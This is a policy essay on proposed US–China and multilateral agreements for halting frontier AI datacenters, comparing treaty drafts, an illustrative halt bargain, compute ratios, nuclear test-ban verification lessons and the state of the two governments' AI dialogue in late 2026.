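*Superintelligence Strategy* mentions joint off-switches but does not give a design for them. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a later proposal that builds on it, says more about who would control them. Member states would gather most frontier compute at a few secure sites under a new international organization, which would develop advanced AI and could cut off a member that broke the rules. Separately, the states would hold remote off-switches over the chips, which a large enough minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could use by acting together. If that failed, a state with the means could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities for this reason.

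The low threshold of 30 percent would stop a few powerful governments from protecting a dangerous project by refusing to act, and no single state could shut down the world's compute. But it would give power to blocs. If all 27 European Union countries joined separately, they could reach the threshold by themselves in an organization of up to 90 members. The United States and China would each need partners to halt anything. Smaller countries might consider this fair, but the American and Chinese governments would probably see it as a reason not to join.

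The strategy's supporters want European governments, among others, to announce in advance what would make them intervene against an AI project. This threat is meant to pressure reluctant states into joining the agreement. Some might therefore join mainly to avoid an attack, and they would have less reason to keep their promises once they felt safe.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose something closer to a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would halt progress toward superintelligence until developers can make it safe, which could take decades. Training runs above about 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. At 40 percent of full speed, Horinger could pass the upper limit in less than nine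 hours, so the agreement would end frontier training there and at every other large site. People could keep using existing models.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a similar proposal, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues that superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. Article V would give countries 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where a new international agency would monitor them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden group of that size would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent of full speed. To cheat on a useful scale, a state would have to connect many such groups, which would make them easier to find.

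Article VII comes closest to an off-switch. If the agency cannot tell whether chips are doing something forbidden, their owner has to power them off, and inspectors make sure they stay off. The agency can also order a pause in an approved training run if the model shows worrying abilities. But the agency cannot shut down a datacenter itself. If a government ignored an order, its datacenters would keep running and the other countries would have to decide how to respond.

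Article XII would permit a country with credible evidence of a serious violation to take "Protective Actions," such as sabotaging the project with a cyberattack, seizing the chips or destroying them by force. Except in an emergency, it would have to try milder measures such as sanctions first. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

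Governments that signed the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would therefore consent in advance to an attack on their own datacenters if they broke the rules, and would promise not to retaliate. This could make an attack less likely to start a war. But each country would judge the evidence for itself and could attack without approval from the agency's council, which would review the attack afterward. A government that believed it was innocent would find it very hard to keep its promise. Article XII also applies to countries that never signed and so made no such promise.

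The two versions differ on who would be in charge. Scher and colleagues propose a council that would start with the United States and China and add others as needed, so at first neither government could outvote the other. The website's draft has a 15-member council with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority could order an inspection of an American site over Washington's objections.

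### An illustrative bargain

A smaller agreement could leave most AI development alone and give each government a limited right to interrupt it. The following bargain between the United States and China is an invention, meant to show where such an agreement might break down:

1. Declaration: each country lists every site with more computing capacity than 10,000 H100s and says which sites do frontier research.
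2. Notice: a government that suspects an intelligence recursion names the site and gives its reasons. The other government has three days to answer.
3. Halt: if the answer is unsatisfactory, the first government can stop research at that site for 14 days, while services for customers keep running. Each government can do this twice a year.
4. Review: inspectors from both countries, with a neutral chair, examine the site's records.
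5. Restoration: research resumes after 14 days unless the inspectors find a violation.

A country could cheat on its declaration by leaving out a site or claiming that a research cluster serves customers. Inspectors could look for missing chips by comparing the declaration with factory and sales records. An honest declaration would also carry a risk, because Beijing could use the American list to find important targets in a war over Taiwan. Satellites have already revealed the largest sites, so the list would mainly add smaller ones.

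Three days' notice would give a developer time to hide its work, since it could copy a large model to a secret site within hours. The agreement could allow a halt before any explanation, but that would make the switch easier to misuse. A compromise would be to block large transfers out of the site as soon as notice arrived, provided Beijing could trust the equipment that blocked them.

Either government could also send a notice to gain an advantage elsewhere. A week before tariff talks, for example, it could accuse Huawei of starting a recursion. Requiring governments to give reasons would discourage this a little. Taking away one of a government's two halts after a baseless accusation would discourage it more, although a government with an honest but weak suspicion might then stay silent.

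Halting research at New Carlisle would achieve little if Anthropic moved it to another datacenter, so the halt would have to apply to the project wherever it ran. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody was running experiments on the chips reserved for customers.

The 14-day limit makes the switch less useful as leverage. By Cleanview's estimate of revenue per megawatt, shutting down all of New Carlisle for two weeks would cost about $400 million to $480 million, and stopping only its research would probably cost less. The United States and China have been discussing tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times. A two-week halt would therefore be a nuisance in a trade dispute, but a halt with no time limit could cost more than $10 billion a year and give Beijing a powerful bargaining tool.

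Taiwan is a harder case because even a short interruption could matter in a military crisis. If armed conflict suspended the right to order a halt, a country that wanted to protect a secret recursion would have a reason to provoke a clash. It would probably be safer for the two governments to keep the right in force and exempt datacenters that run military systems, as long as inspectors could check that nobody was doing frontier research there.

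At the review stage, the accused country could forge records or delay the inspectors, and the accuser could send spies. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would use inspectors both countries had approved, from lists its agency prepared in advance. This would save time because a country could not start rejecting names after an accusation. Inspectors would still see things their own governments wanted to know, and Anthropic and Huawei would both object.

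The rule for restarting also creates a dilemma. If research always resumed after 14 days, the accused country could delay the inspectors for two weeks. If it resumed only with the accuser's consent, the accuser could demand concessions on trade or Taiwan. One solution would be to extend the halt by a day for every day the inspectors could not work. The neutral chair would then decide who was responsible for the delay, so both governments would care a great deal about who the chair was.

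Even if nobody cheated, two halts would stop a project for only 28 days a year. That could interrupt a three-week recursion, but it would barely slow one that lasted a year. The bargain would mainly give governments time to find out what was happening. If the inspectors found a recursion and the accused country refused to end it, the other government would be back to sanctions, sabotage and threats.

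### What would be an equal exchange?

The United States would have more datacenters to expose than its rivals. In May 2025, it hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Most of the 99 large sites in Epoch AI's more recent count are also American. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show whether the American share has changed.

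The table compares three kinds of exchange. It uses invented units of frontier compute and assumes that the United States has 75 and China 15, with the rest in other countries.

| What each government could halt | US compute left running | Chinese compute left running | American advantage if both halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 |
| 10 units | 65 | 5 | 13 to 1 |
| 60 percent of the other's compute | 30 | 6 | 5 to 1 |
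| Everything above 10 units | 10 | 10 | None |

Letting each side shut down an equal amount of the other's compute would leave China much further behind whenever both governments used their switches, even though the exchange sounds fair. Equal percentages would preserve the American lead, so Washington would probably prefer them. Beijing would have good reason to ask that both countries be left with the same amount of compute, especially if it feared that the United States could achieve a breakout with what remained.

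Countries have accepted unequal limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let the United States and Britain each keep five tons of battleships for every three tons that Japan kept. It also named the ships to be scrapped, a provision that the *If Anyone Builds It* draft cites as a precedent. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty. China might accept a limit that reflected its present position, but would probably reject one that kept it behind permanently.

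The Multi-Sovereign strategy would eventually divide access to compute partly by population and need. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a division by population alone would give China the larger share, reversing the current balance. That would make it very hard to win the US government's support for the strategy.

The two countries could also make different concessions. American AI companies are relatively easy to spy on, as Jason Ross Arnold argued, while Chinese projects are harder for outsiders to see. So the United States could let China shut down more American compute in return for more access for inspectors in China. Washington would have to decide how much it needed to learn about Huawei's research to justify letting China shut down the datacenter at New Carlisle.

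Washington could also offer China more chips, but it has been restricting them. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign datacenters, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in making its own. If he is right, more chips would be a valuable concession to Beijing but would also reduce the lead Washington wants to protect.

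### What can negotiators learn from nuclear test bans?

The United States and the Soviet Union spent three decades arguing about how to verify limits on nuclear tests. Explosions in the atmosphere left radioactive traces that each country could detect from outside, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. By early 1963, the Americans were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviets were offering two or three. They could not agree, so that year's Limited Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground.

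The two governments made a useful agreement by restricting what they could already see. The equivalent for AI might be a limit on the size of datacenters, since satellites can find the largest ones. A ban on intelligence recursion is more like a ban on underground tests, because outsiders would need access to the site to check compliance. But because the agreement left out what the governments could not verify, both countries moved their tests underground and continued developing weapons. AI developers could similarly move their work to smaller sites.

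The number of inspections matters less than how well inspectors know where to look. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections per country each year and requires access within 24 hours. Suppose a country has one secret cluster, hidden in one of 400 possible buildings. Inspectors who chose 20 buildings at random would have a 5 percent chance of finding it. If intelligence agencies narrowed the list to 40, the chance would be 50 percent. The draft therefore protects whistleblowers and forbids countries from interfering with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance.

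A second dispute concerned the size of underground tests. In 1974, the two countries signed a treaty limiting them to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from the tremors they caused. But the rock under the main Soviet test site carried tremors more efficiently than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so some early estimates were too high. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The governments then agreed on better ways to check compliance, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

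AI inspectors could make a similar mistake if they assumed that a Huawei cluster used power the same way as an American one. The two governments could reduce this danger with a joint experiment. Engineers at Horinger would run several known jobs, such as training a model and running one for customers, while American inspectors recorded the site's power use and network traffic. Chinese inspectors would do the same at New Carlisle. Neither country would have to limit anything, so the experiment could come well before a switch. It could also reveal false alarms before anyone had the right to halt a datacenter because of one.

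A nuclear explosion sends out tremors whether or not anyone cooperates, which gave test-ban verification an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. The Soviet biological weapons program may be a closer comparison. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which had no provision for inspections, and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop the weapons it had promised to give up. Western governments learned the program's true size only from defectors.

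### What had Washington and Beijing agreed to by December 2026?

The two governments' AI dialogue grew out of their trade talks. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns in New York shortly before the September summit. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session. The governments then scheduled the next one for November 27 and prepared for it through their trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

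Having the same officials handle both subjects is convenient, but it also makes it easier to trade one for the other. The truce in the two countries' trade war runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures after the new chip restrictions in November and could again restrict exports of minerals that American industry needs. If each country had already been able to shut down the other's datacenters, officials would have had another way to apply pressure in the same negotiations.

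The channel for reporting AI incidents could carry the kind of notice the illustrative bargain requires. The governments have announced nothing that would cover the other four steps, which need declared sites, a right to order a halt, inspectors and rules for restarting.

Both governments have spoken in favor of restraint. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding as a rule about military operations. Xi was broader and vaguer, telling Trump that China and the United States should work to "ensure that AI remains under human control," according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific limits on military systems. It also reports that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear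 weapons in human hands.

Beijing may also object to an arrangement that only two countries control. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That position fits a treaty with a large council better than one with the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose as a starting point.

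The president is the main obstacle in Washington. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, although he also said people had to watch the technology carefully. He seems unlikely to give Beijing a shutdown switch at New Carlisle. Bessent argued in November that American companies needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, a mutual halt would weaken American security even if China complied fully.

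Others reject a limited switch because they think it would do too little. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called on Congress in November to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. Scher and colleagues likewise think preventing superintelligence is the only acceptable course for now. A bargain that let both countries resume after 14 days would not remove the danger they fear. Scher and colleagues also doubt two countries would be enough. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

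Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they propose, and suggest building up to it in stages. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that Washington and Beijing might prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, and build trust from there. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The trade truce expires less than four weeks after that, so they will probably spend more time on tariffs and minerals than on datacenters.
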